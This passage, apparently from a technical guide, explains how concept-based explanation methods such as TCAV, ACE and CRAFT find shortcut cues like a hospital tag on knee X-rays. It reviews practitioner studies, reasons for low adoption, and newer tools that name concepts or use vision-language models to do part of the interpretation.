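Once the engineer can paste the tag, they can test its effect more directly. The engineer can take 300 healthy knees from hospital B that the network classifies correctly, paste the tag onto each image, and run the network again. Suppose 60 of them change to "arthritis", while a blank patch of the same size changes only 3. The tag alone is then enough to cause false alarms, and the engineer knows roughly how often. A TCAV score would add little. TCAV is more useful for suspected cues that are hard to add to or remove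 from a picture, such as whether the patient stood or lay down for the X-ray. It also suits snow, because collecting 50 photographs of snow is easier than convincingly removing it from under a wolf.

The team now has to choose how to fix this. It could add X-rays of healthy knees from hospital A, but it would need another 3,000 to make arthritis as rare among the tagged X-rays as among the others. Covering the corner of every X-ray, in training and in use, takes almost no work. But the network could then learn to recognise hospital A by the contrast of its machine's images, which predicts arthritis just as well.

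With the corner covered, pasting a tag there can't change the model's output, so that test is worth repeating only with tags in other places. The false alarm rate on new X-rays of healthy knees from hospital A is a more informative check. With only 50 X-rays, a fall from ten false alarms to four could still be luck, so the team needs a few hundred. It should also test the model on X-rays from a third hospital whose images weren't in the training data.

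Repeating TCAV on the repaired network requires a new CAV, because retraining changes what the activations mean. The new score could stay high even if the tag now has almost no effect, since TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect.

The repaired network may do worse on the original test set, where the tag did predict arthritis. Someone with authority over the release has to accept the lower score.

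### Who does the work and what it costs

The times in this table are rough estimates, because the studies of practitioners described below didn't measure them.

| Task | Who acts | Images | Computing | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the errors by hospital and inspect them | Engineer and radiologist | 1,000 test X-rays the team already has | Almost none | A day |
| Search for unknown suspects with CRAFT | Engineer runs it, radiologist names the groups | 500 X-rays, cut into 5,000 crops | Small | Two or three days the first time |
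| Test a suspect with TCAV | Engineer with xAI expertise | 2,300 X-rays, mostly for contrast | About 2% of a training run | Two or three days the first time |
| Paste the tag and a blank patch | Engineer | 300 X-rays, each run three times | Almost none | Half a day |
| Repair and retrain | Engineer | All 4,000 training X-rays | At least one full training run | A day or two, plus waiting |
| Confirm on new data | Radiologist labels, engineer tests, release manager decides | 500 new X-rays | Almost none | 17 hours for the radiologist, at two minutes per X-ray |

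The figure for TCAV is based on 2,300 X-rays: 100 with the tag, 20 batches of 100 without it, and 200 of arthritic knees to score. The gradient for each knee doesn't depend on the CAV, so the software can compute it once and reuse it for every batch. A training run that goes through 4,000 X-rays 30 times processes 120,000 images, about 50 times as many as TCAV.

Computing is therefore a minor cost. A three-day test showing that the tag is harmless may still save money, because the alternative is often to retrain the network based on a guess.

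Examples of the tag are also unusually easy to produce, since anyone can recognise it and software can paste it into images. In pathology, someone has to mark features such as abnormal glands on microscope slides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 studies and described TCAV and similar methods as "underutilized" because such annotations are expensive and vary between specialists. The annotations require scarce subject knowledge, which better training in xAI would do little to supply.

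### What practitioners use

Nobody seems to have counted the teams that use TCAV, ACE or CRAFT. The evidence on adoption comes from interviews and small surveys, most of which cover explanation methods in general.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2020) draws on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 30 of these people described how their organisations used explanations, mostly to let engineers check a model before release. None had deployed a global method, though some had studied such methods in research. At the time, TCAV was about two years old and CRAFT didn't exist. The researchers chose to focus on local explanations because these were already more popular, so they had little reason to ask why global ones were less popular.

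*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), a later and more relevant study, is based on interviews with 18 data scientists and engineers from 17 companies and public organisations, all with at least three years in the job. The researchers described a network that helps blind people by identifying rooms, and asked each participant whether it was ready for release. They chose example pictures suggesting that the network might rely on shortcuts, such as the televisions that appeared in all the living rooms.

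Almost all of the 18 participants started with the accuracy figures and the photographs the network got wrong. Saliency maps were the only explanations any of them said they used, apart from one person who also used a tool for grouping similar images. Participants were interested in what the network had learned, since 17 discussed it, but they treated it as secondary. One reported no longer looking at saliency maps at 99.9% accuracy.

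Most also skipped the validation step. They formed a hypothesis from a few pictures, changed the data or the network and checked whether accuracy improved. Only three said they would test the hypothesis first, for example by masking part of a picture.

Some participants wanted things that concept methods already partly offer. One wanted to see how objects were distributed across all the misclassified dining rooms, and others wanted to ask whether the network had learned a particular unwanted feature. But when the interviewers showed them unfamiliar explanations, only half of the more experienced participants could think of a use for dataset-level explanations in words, and the least experienced couldn't think of a use even for saliency maps.

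The same research group also observed people working with concepts in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022). They trained a network to recognise ten bird species and planted faults in it. For example, every gila woodpecker in the training photographs appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. Eighteen practitioners then had an hour each to find the faults, using software that combined saliency maps with statistics about concepts, such as how often a cactus was salient when the network predicted "gila woodpecker".

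Two-thirds of them found faults, and the best found seven. They also proposed specific repairs. Five suggested changing the classes, for example by separating male pine grosbeaks, which are red, from the yellow females that the network confused with goldfinches. Participants rarely looked for shortcuts behind correct answers unless the researchers prompted them, so some came across the cactus only while investigating a different error.

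This is good evidence that developers can use concepts, but the software contained none of the three methods. The researchers rejected TCAV as too slow for interactive use and ACE as less complete than their own method, SECA, which uses paid online workers to describe the highlighted parts of the images. They had also prepared everything in advance, so participants did not have to collect pictures, choose a layer or run a significance test.

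The part of the software most like TCAV let people type in a suspected concept and see how it related to the network's outputs. Only half of the participants used it. One who worked with medical images saw a use for it and wanted to ask directly about background objects in X-rays, such as parts of a pacemaker.

The 2022 paper also reports 18 earlier interviews about a room classifier, much like those in the 2023 paper. The two sets of interviews may overlap, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

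More recent studies suggest that use is still limited. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people, most of them in fields that European law treats as high-risk, such as health care. Seven of the ten, including three of the six developers, used explanations little or not at all. Those who used them wanted tools that worked straight away. The developers mostly relied on standard networks and spent their effort on data, so an explanation helped them only if they could learn something about their data from it.

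In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 24 of whom had used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps. They also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and it classified 31% as being about concepts and 18% as being about feature attribution. Many of the concept papers probably concern sparse autoencoders for language models, so the survey and the paper counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, practitioners clearly aren't staying away from concept methods because of a shortage of research on them.

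### Why so few teams use concept methods

In 2022, Huang and colleagues suggested that concept methods had seen "little broad application" because users must either create concepts by hand or explore the many that automatic methods produce. They also mentioned a lack of easy-to-use software. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues instead suggested that the reason was the need for expert interpretation. Neither group tested its explanation, but each possible explanation leads to a different prediction.

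| Possible main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The methods require xAI expertise | People who know explanation methods well use them, and others try them but can't interpret the output |
| Developers haven't heard of them | Developers ask for something similar and adopt the methods once they see them |
| They give no pass-or-fail number | Developers look at explanations occasionally but leave them out of routine tests |
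| They don't lead to a clear repair | Developers find a fault and don't know what to change |
| Their reliability is doubtful | Developers avoid other explanation methods with similar problems |
| They need access to activations | Teams that own their network use them, and outsiders can't |
| The software is old | People use the methods wherever a current library offers them |
| There are cheaper ways to find failing images | Developers start from errors and photographs, and often stop there |

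Developers do use saliency maps, even though these share four problems with concept methods. Most kinds need access to the inside of the network, they give no pass-or-fail number, they don't suggest a repair, and researchers have often questioned their reliability. These problems may explain why explanations of every kind remain optional, but they can't explain why developers choose saliency maps over concepts.

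Reliability seems to have little influence on which methods people choose. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Eight said they hadn't checked whether the explanation was faithful to the model, or had assumed it was.

The lack of a pass-or-fail number better explains why even interested teams don't use concept methods routinely. An accuracy test can block a release automatically, but no TCAV score means "safe". Balayn and colleagues found that their participants worried about what the network had learned but had no way to measure it. A concept method can, however, lead to a test with a threshold. After finding the tag, the arthritis team could block any release in which pasting a tag changes the answer for more than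 3 of 300 X-rays. If none change, the true rate is probably below 1%. The team would then need TCAV or CRAFT only for the original investigation, so how often teams use these methods could understate how useful they are.

Evidence is mixed on whether developers lack a clear way to repair a fault. The practitioners in the bird study had plenty of ideas for repairs, but the sessions ended before anyone tried them. Balayn and colleagues noted in 2023 that no tool supported targeted correction. Researchers have since improved methods for removing a concept's influence, but a developer still has to find the code and adapt it. Most developers would probably collect more data first, which they can do however they found the fault.

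Lack of access to a model's activations is mainly a problem for outsiders. A hospital that buys a closed product can't extract its activations, so it can't run TCAV, ACE or CRAFT. For such products, Innani and colleagues recommend methods that change the input and observe the output. The developers in these studies mostly worked on their own organisation's models, so lack of access can't have been their main obstacle.

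ACE's code is the most dated of the three, since both of the networks it supports are designs from the mid-2010s. Xplique's version of CRAFT leaves out the recursive step. Software is the smallest obstacle for TCAV, which Captum offers to PyTorch users in the same library as several saliency methods. If old software were the main problem, these users would have adopted TCAV more readily. But even in Captum, a saliency map needs only a network and an image, while TCAV also needs folders of examples and a series of decisions from the user.

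The evidence supports alternatives that take less work. Developers already look at misclassified photographs, and newer tools make this more systematic. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaVision, a tool for finding groups of images on which a network fails. The user describes a group in words, and the software retrieves matching images from a collection of billions. The user then marks the network's wrong answers, and the software searches for more images like those failures. In the study, groups that people found this way had failure rates two to three times as high as those of groups found by automatic clustering. Further training on the failures also corrected them on new images, without lowering the network's ordinary accuracy.

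AdaVision doesn't require activations, CAVs or a significance test, and it produces a failure rate that a manager can understand. For everyday photographs, a team seems to have little reason to start with TCAV instead. But AdaVision only finds which images fail, and the user has to work out why. It also needs suitable images to search, and a collection gathered from the web is unlikely to contain many images of healthy knees with the right hospital's tag.

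Lack of awareness is the explanation with the most direct support. Balayn and colleagues concluded that their participants didn't use research tools because they hadn't heard of them. None of the 18 had taken a course that taught them a procedure for handling failures. Their wish for summaries across many images also suggests that they didn't know about the tools. But lack of awareness can't fully explain why the tools went unused, because half of the experienced participants still saw no use for an unfamiliar explanation after the interviewers had shown it to them.

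The best evidence on xAI expertise comes from the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. Of the 34 respondents, 15 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, nine were unsure how to set its parameters, and 15 had difficulty explaining the results to end users. One would expect such problems if expertise were scarce.

However, all 34 had already used an explanation method, so their answers aren't evidence of why other people never start. Many of them were researchers, who presumably know more about xAI than most developers. If they can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, this may be because the field has no agreed test, as Moshkovitz and colleagues argue. Training more experts wouldn't solve that problem. Only 13 respondents mentioned trouble fitting explanations into their workflow, the difficulty that, according to the 2025 claim, comes from the need for experts.

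In the bird study, the developers with the most experience in computer vision were the least willing to try unfamiliar explanations, while people with less experience switched more freely between saliency maps and concept statistics. This seems to contradict the claim, but experience in computer vision is mostly in model engineering, and the study didn't measure xAI expertise separately. Some of the least experienced participants also found no more than one fault and didn't know where to begin, so being open to a method doesn't guarantee success with it.

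Most developers seem to stop before they have results to interpret, because they don't know about the methods, have a quicker way to investigate an error, or don't want to assemble the pictures. Expertise probably matters more to the smaller number who do run one of the methods. It may also matter indirectly, since a method that requires many informed decisions is harder to package as the ready-made tool that developers say they want.

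None of these studies ran anything like a fair test of the expertise claim. Such a test would give similar teams the same faulty network and vary one obstacle at a time. One group could receive prepared concept pictures, another a specialist to interpret the output, and another a short demonstration of what the method can do. If the specialist did most to increase how often teams used the method again, the expertise claim would be right.

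### When it is reasonable to require an expert

Even if the methods require an expert, this isn't always a defect. A hospital wouldn't reject a statistical analysis of a drug trial because nurses couldn't perform it. A medical network may be audited only once per release, and a mistaken conclusion could harm many patients. A week of a specialist's time is a small part of the product's cost. But a team that retrains its network every night can't wait a week for each result.

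Concept methods are also well suited to audits. The auditor can list features the model may be wrongly relying on, such as tags, rulers and types of scanner, and test each with a method chosen in advance. Having to justify the choice of pictures, layer and comparison is a nuisance in daily work, but in an audit it gives other specialists something to check.

Innani and colleagues support a version of this approach. They propose requiring several explanation methods and tests at different hospitals for high-risk uses in pathology, while a simple visual check may be enough for low-risk ones. They also want regulators to train people to review the results. Neither American nor European approval rules currently specify how much evidence from explanations is enough, so a company that pays for a careful TCAV study can't know whether it will count. Only three of the 34 respondents to Moshkovitz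 and colleagues gave regulatory compliance as a reason for using explanations.

Some people think an audit does not need explanations. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 cancer specialists and other experts that considered performance and generalisation to new patients essential for AI tests, but explainability only recommended. On this view, a tool that works in a good clinical trial is acceptable to use even if no one can explain how it works. The argument is strongest when the trial covers the conditions in which people will use the tool. If every hospital in the trial prints the same tag, the trial will not reveal the shortcut, just as the original test set did not, and no one will think of testing without the tag unless someone already suspects it.

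Requiring expert audits would also leave the earlier stages of development uncovered. If an auditor discovers the tag just before release, the team may have to collect thousands of new X-rays, when an engineer who had split the errors by hospital could have found it months earlier. An outside auditor also needs access to the network's activations to run TCAV, ACE or CRAFT, so the contract or the regulation first has to require the company to provide it.

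## Tools that take over part of the interpretation

Researchers have built tools that do some of the work TCAV, ACE and CRAFT leave to the user. The simplest help people browse the output. Others look for clearer concepts, name them or write the explanation in sentences, and the most automated run the whole investigation. As a tool takes over more steps, the user usually sees less of the evidence behind its answer.

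### Browsing the concepts

When Huang and colleagues ran ACE on 143 ImageNet classes, they got 1,211 concepts, too many to read as a list. Their software, ConceptExplainer, runs ACE and TCAV in the background, drops concepts whose TCAV scores don't differ significantly from 0.5, and groups similar concepts from different classes. It shows the groups as tiles on a map, which users can click through to see the image pieces. A user who compares "white wolf" with "Samoyed" can see that both classes have a white fur concept, which may explain why the network confuses them.

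Ten people who had never heard of concept-based explanation tried the software after a short introduction to TCAV and ACE. Nine were graduate students in computer science and the tenth was a data analyst, though Huang and colleagues call them non-experts. The sessions averaged 86 minutes. Most participants rated the software easy to learn, and a couple discovered without prompting that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" show tigers. The study collected ratings and comments, but it had no comparison group and didn't assess whether participants' conclusions about the network were right.

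ConceptExplainer made the numbers easier to find, but participants still had to interpret them and make sense of the concepts. Some got stuck on groups of image pieces with no common theme. Participants also asked questions that the display couldn't answer, such as why the network classified cabs correctly when the concepts all had a negative influence. Someone with xAI expertise would know that TCAV's sensitivities don't add up to the class score and leave out the scores of competing classes, so the network can easily classify an image correctly even when the sensitivities are negative.

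### Clearer concepts and maps

Grobrügge and colleagues tried to get rid of the meaningless groups. Their method, HU-MCD, divides the photographs with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on object outlines that people had drawn or checked. Its segments are more likely than ACE's to contain a whole wheel and nothing else.

HU-MCD also represents each concept by several directions instead of one. It splits an image's activation into one part per concept plus a remainder, and the contributions of all these parts, including the remainder, add up exactly to the class score. Users can tell from a large remainder that the concepts leave much unexplained. In one example, the concepts reached a completeness of 0.66, where 1 means they cover everything.

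In an online study, 41 people did the same kind of matching task as in Zhang and colleagues' study, again choosing from five groups. They also marked which groups they could recognise.

| Method | Correct matches | Groups people could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD, the method HU-MCD extends | 31.2% | 50.3% |

This is a large improvement on ACE, though the study didn't include CRAFT. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, so the percentages are probably a little high for all three methods. Even so, people couldn't recognise a third of HU-MCD's groups, and the user still has to name the rest.

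De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, kept TCAV's user-defined concepts but added two things TCAV lacks, a map of where the concept appears in an image and a measure of how much it contributes. They compute the CAV as the difference between two averages and then average it over positions. This leaves one weight $p_k$ for each feature map $F_k$, the grid of values that a single measurement produces across the picture. The concept map is

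$$M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k F_k\Big).$$

A concept map is bright where the activations resemble the concept. If the map for "striped" is bright on the grass behind a zebra, the user can see that something is wrong with the concept activation vector (CAV) without knowing any geometry.

Visual-TCAV measures a concept's contribution by increasing the activations from zero to their actual values and adding up the effect on the class score along the way. It then counts the share from the concept's feature maps and the bright area of the map. When a network labelled an ox "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

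De Santis and colleagues tested this on a variant of the caption experiment from the TCAV paper. They trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, varying the share of pictures with letter tags from 0% to 100%, and then tested them on pictures with the wrong tags. Networks trained with more tags made more mistakes, and Visual-TCAV's numbers mostly followed the shift from object to tag. TCAV's scores for the objects hardly changed across the first four networks. This was reasonable in that those four still classified more than 95% of untagged pictures correctly, but the scores didn't show how much more the networks relied on the tags.

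The fifth network had learned to call anything without a cucumber or taxi tag a zebra, and it ignored the zebra tag. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra tag almost no importance, but it scores only concepts that are present, so it couldn't show that the network relied on the absence of the other two tags. Someone had to discover that rule by testing the network. With more than two classes, the method also discards negative contributions, so it can't show that a concept counts against a class. The user still needs about 30 example pictures per concept. De Santis and colleagues name this effort as the main limitation and say it may discourage adoption.

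### Defining a concept in words

Text can replace the example pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, make a CAV from a phrase with the help of CLIP. They pass the same photographs through CLIP and through the classifier, and train a linear layer $h$ to convert CLIP's numbers into the classifier's activations. Because phrases share CLIP's space with pictures, $h$ can convert them too:

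$$v_C = h(\text{CLIP}(\text{"striped"})).$$

Training also includes a second layer that converts in the opposite direction, with a penalty if converting a phrase and then converting it back changes it.

TextCAVs works at the last layer before the class scores, where the gradient of a class score is the same for every image. The sensitivity of a class to a phrase is therefore the dot product of the phrase's vector and that gradient, which can be calculated without any images. TextCAVs ranks phrases by this sensitivity, so a user who suspects that the model relies on a concept can type it in and immediately see the result.

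To test whether this method finds real faults, Nicolson and colleagues planted one in a network for chest X-rays. They removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so the network could learn to spot the device instead of the disease. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by their influence on the "collapsed lung" class. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned support devices and only two related to the disease. For a network trained on the normal data, 13 mentioned support devices and 28 related to the disease.

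The result is convincing when the two lists are side by side. But a developer normally has only one network, and would have to decide what 13 sentences about devices mean. The researchers list three possible causes and couldn't tell which was responsible. The normal network may also use devices as a shortcut, the conversion from CLIP may be inaccurate, or the gradient may be noisy. Bad conversions do happen, as with the farmland that seemed to depend on "memorial".

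TextCAVs removes the need to collect pictures. *LG-CAV* has a similar aim and, according to its 2024 paper, trains CAVs with guidance from a vision-language model. Subject knowledge is still necessary, for example to know that a Swan-Ganz catheter is a device and not a symptom. Nicolson and colleagues say that a human expert would ideally go through the list.

### Naming concepts automatically

ACE and CRAFT find a group of images first and need a name for it afterward. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a typical way to supply one. The software trains a linear classifier to separate CLIP's numbers for images in the group from those for other images. It then runs 20,000 common English words through the same classifier and names the group with the highest-scoring word. The method in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*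 (2024) first crops the 100 most relevant images to the area that produced the response, so that a jersey is less likely to get a name that describes the whole basketball court.

Choosing the highest-scoring word produces a name even if no word fits. A group of pale, soft surfaces might be named "snow" because the list contains no better word. *CFM* (2026) reports that existing word lists are often too limited for fine-grained concepts, and that the standard sentence templates bias the names towards nouns. A stripe pattern could then be named "zebra". *DisParQ* (2026) also names concepts from a fixed vocabulary and fits the link to language separately for each dataset, so the same concept could have different names in two datasets. Showing the five best words with their scores would at least let the user see when the top word was barely ahead.

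Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, choose the names before looking for the concepts. Their method, LAD, reverses part of CRAFT. CRAFT has to find both the concept amounts $U$ and the directions $W$ that rebuild the activations $A$. LAD asks a language model for about 25 visual features of the class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. CLIP then measures how well each phrase fits each position in the picture, with a small red circle drawn there to mark the place. These measurements form a fixed table $S$, and LAD only has to find the directions:

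$$A \approx SW^{\mathsf T}.$$

Fixing one table should also remove most of the ambiguity in CRAFT's factorisation.

On 500 ImageNet classes, LAD scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion, where higher is better in both tests. CRAFT scored 0.918 and 0.808. FACE did better than LAD on deletion, with 0.939, but doesn't name its concepts. These scores show that LAD's directions matter to the network, but not that their names are right, because deleting a direction called "pointy ears" would change the network's output just as much if the direction stood for the cat's whole head.

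Like TCAV, LAD can miss a concept that nobody thought to propose. A language model asked about arthritic knees will probably suggest narrowed joints and bone spurs, but not a tag that appears on one hospital's images. CRAFT could at least return an unnamed group of image crops with letters in them.

### Letting a model read the heatmaps

The 2025 paper that complained about expert interpretation also proposed a remedy. Nguyen and colleagues have a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in words, judge the explanations. Their pipeline has four steps:

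1. The classifier labels an image, and a saliency method such as Grad-CAM gives each pixel an importance $v$ between 0 and 1.
2. The software blacks out the unimportant pixels by multiplying each one by

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\alpha(\beta - v))}.$$

3. The VLM receives the masked image and the predicted label. It writes an evaluation and a justification, and gives a score from 0, for a visible area irrelevant to the object, to 5, for one that covers the whole object and nothing else.
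4. The user chooses which scores count as high, and the software sorts the images into four cells according to the score and whether the classifier was right.

In the second step, $\beta$ sets the cutoff and $\alpha$ its sharpness. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 25$, a pixel of importance 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness and a pixel of importance 0.3 keeps 8%. The mask avoids a problem with ordinary heatmaps, whose colours can hide details the VLM needs.

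Nguyen and colleagues scored 200 images themselves and compared their scores with those of two VLMs. They also read the VLMs' texts and rejected any with wrong information or a score that didn't match the justification.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-1.5-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores, masked image | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with human scores, coloured heatmap | 0.53 | 0.41 |
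| Texts accepted, masked image | 85.58% | 79.41% |
| Texts accepted, coloured heatmap | 75.62% | 54.22% |

The human scorers agreed with each other (average correlation 0.71) more than the VLMs agreed with them. A higher cutoff raised Gemini's correlation to 0.64, but the researchers tried the settings on the same images they used to measure the improvement. The annotators had also invented the pipeline, so independent readers might have accepted fewer texts. Newer models have long since replaced both VLMs, and a current one would probably do better, although that would need a new test.

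The pipeline doesn't run TCAV, ACE or CRAFT. It summarises where saliency maps are bright across a dataset, which is useful, but it can't determine whether a highlighted zebra mattered for its stripes or its shape. A better VLM wouldn't fix this, because its input would still be only saliency maps. The scoring is also based on the assumption that a good classifier uses the entire object, so a network that reliably recognised zebras from one patch of stripes would get a low score for capturing "only a small part of the object".

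This may explain a strange result in the appendix. ConvNeXt-tiny labelled 95.5% of the test images correctly and ResNet18 only 69.5%, yet the pipeline put 28.5% of ConvNeXt-tiny's images in the "misunderstood object" cell and only 4.5% of ResNet18's. The more accurate network may rely on stranger clues, or Grad-CAM may work less well on it. Someone who doesn't know how saliency methods fail would probably attribute the result to the network.

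### Can the pipeline detect a biased network?

Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 networks to tell cats from dogs, some of them on data in which the cat pictures had a red dot in the top right corner. They ran the pipeline on 20 training images per network and counted problem cases, meaning wrong answers or low scores. The share of problem cases correlated with the type of training at −0.70, which they interpret as more problems in the biased networks.

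The averages in the paper's appendix show the direction of the relationship. The negative correlation alone doesn't, because the paper doesn't say how it coded the two kinds of training. If 1 stood for biased training and 0 for normal training, the correlation would mean the opposite, that the biased networks had fewer problems.

| Classifier's answer | VLM's score | Name of the cell | Normal networks | Biased networks |
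|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Correct | 71.3% | 50.5% |
| Right | Low | Misunderstood object | 28.7% | 47.1% |
| Wrong | High | Attend to wrong object | 0% | 2.4% |
| Wrong | Low | Lack of understanding | 0% | 0% |

Problem cases made up 28.7% of the images for normal networks and 49.5% for biased ones, so the interpretation is right. The minus sign must come from coding normal training as the higher number.

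The difference is about six problem images out of 20 for a normal network versus ten for a biased one. A developer with a single network and eight problem images wouldn't know what to conclude, because the paper gives no cutoff and no rate of false alarms. The test also counts only the scores, not how often the VLM's text mentioned a red dot, which the developer would need to know to fix the data. Nguyen and colleagues advise using the pipeline only as a supporting tool, with the researcher making the decisions.

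### Explanations in a specialist's vocabulary

Doctors and biologists may prefer explanations that use the terms of their own field. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) worked with ultrasound images of ovarian masses and 34 concepts that clinical experts helped choose. They converted a medical network's activations into the space of BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and built a concept bottleneck model on top.

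When the diagnosis is wrong, the software looks for the smallest set of concepts that would correct it. It ranks the concepts by gradient and tries every on-off combination of the first one, then the first two, and so on. A doctor can then judge whether the decisive concept is a real clinical sign or an artefact, such as text printed on the scan. The researchers also used the successful corrections to retrain the last step of the model. On images unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, or about eight more correct diagnoses out of 644.

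However, the concepts belong to the new bottleneck model. On the ordinary test images, the original system was right 89% of the time and the bottleneck model 85%, so the two must sometimes disagree. A fault in the bottleneck model may not exist in the system the hospital uses.

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUENT, a system published in November whose explanations are further removed from the network's own workings. Experts write both the concepts and the rules. The rule for a green metallic sweat bee, for instance, is that it has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hair on its hind legs. Separate predictors detect whether each concept is present. FLUENT selects the rule that best fits their outputs and the classifier's label, allowing for how often each is wrong.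 It then highlights the green parts in the photograph and shows a fuzzy bee from another picture, so that a beginner can see what is missing.

This is a good way to teach someone about bees, but, as Mirhaji and colleagues state, it isn't evidence of how the classifier recognised the bee. FLUENT could present the rule about the green head even if the classifier had relied on the flower in the background.

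FLUENT's confidence figure is also easy to misread. It is a rule's share of the total support for all the rules, so it can be high even when none of them fits well. If one rule has a support of 0.029 and the others have 0.001 between them, the confidence is 0.967. With one of the networks, the classifier labelled 99.7% of the bee photographs correctly, but FLUENT chose the right rule for only 85.8%, with an average confidence of 0.967. The researchers warn against using a confidence threshold to decide which explanations to show, and they haven't yet tested FLUENT with users.

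### Handing over the whole investigation

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, March 2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also suits someone who has bought a closed product. It starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object", has an image generator draw it, and records the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. One language model suggests how to change the prompt and a second rewrites it. The loop stops when the classifier has predicted the target class ten times in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each round takes 15 seconds on two expensive graphics processors, so a difficult class can take four hours.

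UNBOX also tests the important words from successful prompts one at a time and returns the five that activate the class most. For the class "snorkel" on one network, pictures of water, waves and sea animals were often enough to activate it. The user still has to look at the pictures, because a generator prompted with "water" might well add a swimmer with a snorkel. UNBOX would then credit the word with activation caused by something else in the image.

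Carnemolla and colleagues compared the words from UNBOX with the true class names. On a ResNet50, the similarity was 0.64, against 0.77 for CLIP-Dissect, which has full access to the network and to data. On a vision transformer, UNBOX did better, with 0.49 against 0.27. The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are hard to interpret, because a tool that correctly reported a shortcut would score worse than one that just guessed the class name.

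Their test on Waterbirds is more informative. In this dataset, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A version of UNBOX that also used a VLM to describe the generated pictures found "water" and "branch". Carnemolla and colleagues used such words to sort the training images into groups and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% achieved with the true groups. (The repair needs the training images, so the buyer of a closed product could find the problem but not fix it this way.)

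UNBOX works less well when clues are hard to put into words. For example, it performed poorly on howler monkeys, which are photographed among dense foliage with subtle textures. CRAFT could still show such a texture as a group of image crops.

Other agents work more like researchers. The one in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) proposes attributes that a classifier might rely on, designs experiments and revises its ideas. It must then test its conclusion on new images with and without the attribute, and it starts again if the conclusion fails. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that studies the components of a language model. In each round, it lists three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. The run ends when it submits a final hypothesis. The first agent's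 compulsory test on new images seems safer.

None of these agents runs TCAV, ACE or CRAFT. A coding agent could probably extract the activations, repeat the runs and try several layers, which would remove most of the model engineering. These papers don't test whether such an agent would also detect that all the striped objects were T-shirts.

### Is a wrong sentence worse than no sentence?

Automation still has advantages despite these faults. Few people would read 5,000 sentences or 1,211 concepts by hand. A name also gives a beginner a claim to test, such as "the network relies on snow", which may turn out to be false. An unnamed group of pale image pieces doesn't provide one, and the participants who got stuck on such groups in ConceptExplainer learned nothing from them.

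But people may accept a grammatical sentence as a conclusion, whereas an unlabelled group looks unfinished and gives them a reason to examine the pictures. Like the concepts in the blackjack experiment, a sentence may also make people readier to follow a model whether or not the model is right. None of the tests of these tools compared how readily people doubt a wrong sentence and a wrong group, so this danger is plausible but unmeasured. Errors also accumulate. If 85.58% of a VLM's texts are acceptable and the errors are independent, a report with ten texts has about a 79% chance of containing at least one bad one.

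The best protection is probably to draw a testable prediction from the explanation. In *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used a tool that lists the named components behind a CLIP prediction and lets the user turn each one down. In one task, the model labelled a woman a nurse instead of a doctor, and participants could switch off the component named "woman" to see whether the answer changed. All eight corrected the mistakes in both of their tasks, some without identifying the cause. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on how plausible the explanation sounded. They also worried that switching off a component would have side effects, and that a correction for one image might not work for others.

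A non-expert can do something similar without access to the network's activations. Suppose a tool reports that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow:

1. Cover the sentence and describe the pictures behind it, in case another name, such as "white fur", fits as well as "snow".
2. Try the classifier on white dogs on grass and dark dogs on snow, as before, with about 20 photographs of each. Write down beforehand what it should answer under each explanation.
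3. Give the tool a question with a known answer, for example by pairing a heatmap mask with the wrong photograph. If the text is just as confident as before, its confidence means little.

For a long report, the user can check a random sample of sentences. If all 20 sentences in the sample pass, the share of wrong sentences in the report is probably below 14%.

With X-rays, the second step requires a radiologist, who knows which other signs tend to accompany the suspected one. The procedure can only test what the tool has reported. If a hospital's tag is missing from the tool's vocabulary, every sentence in the report could pass even though the network still uses the tag.
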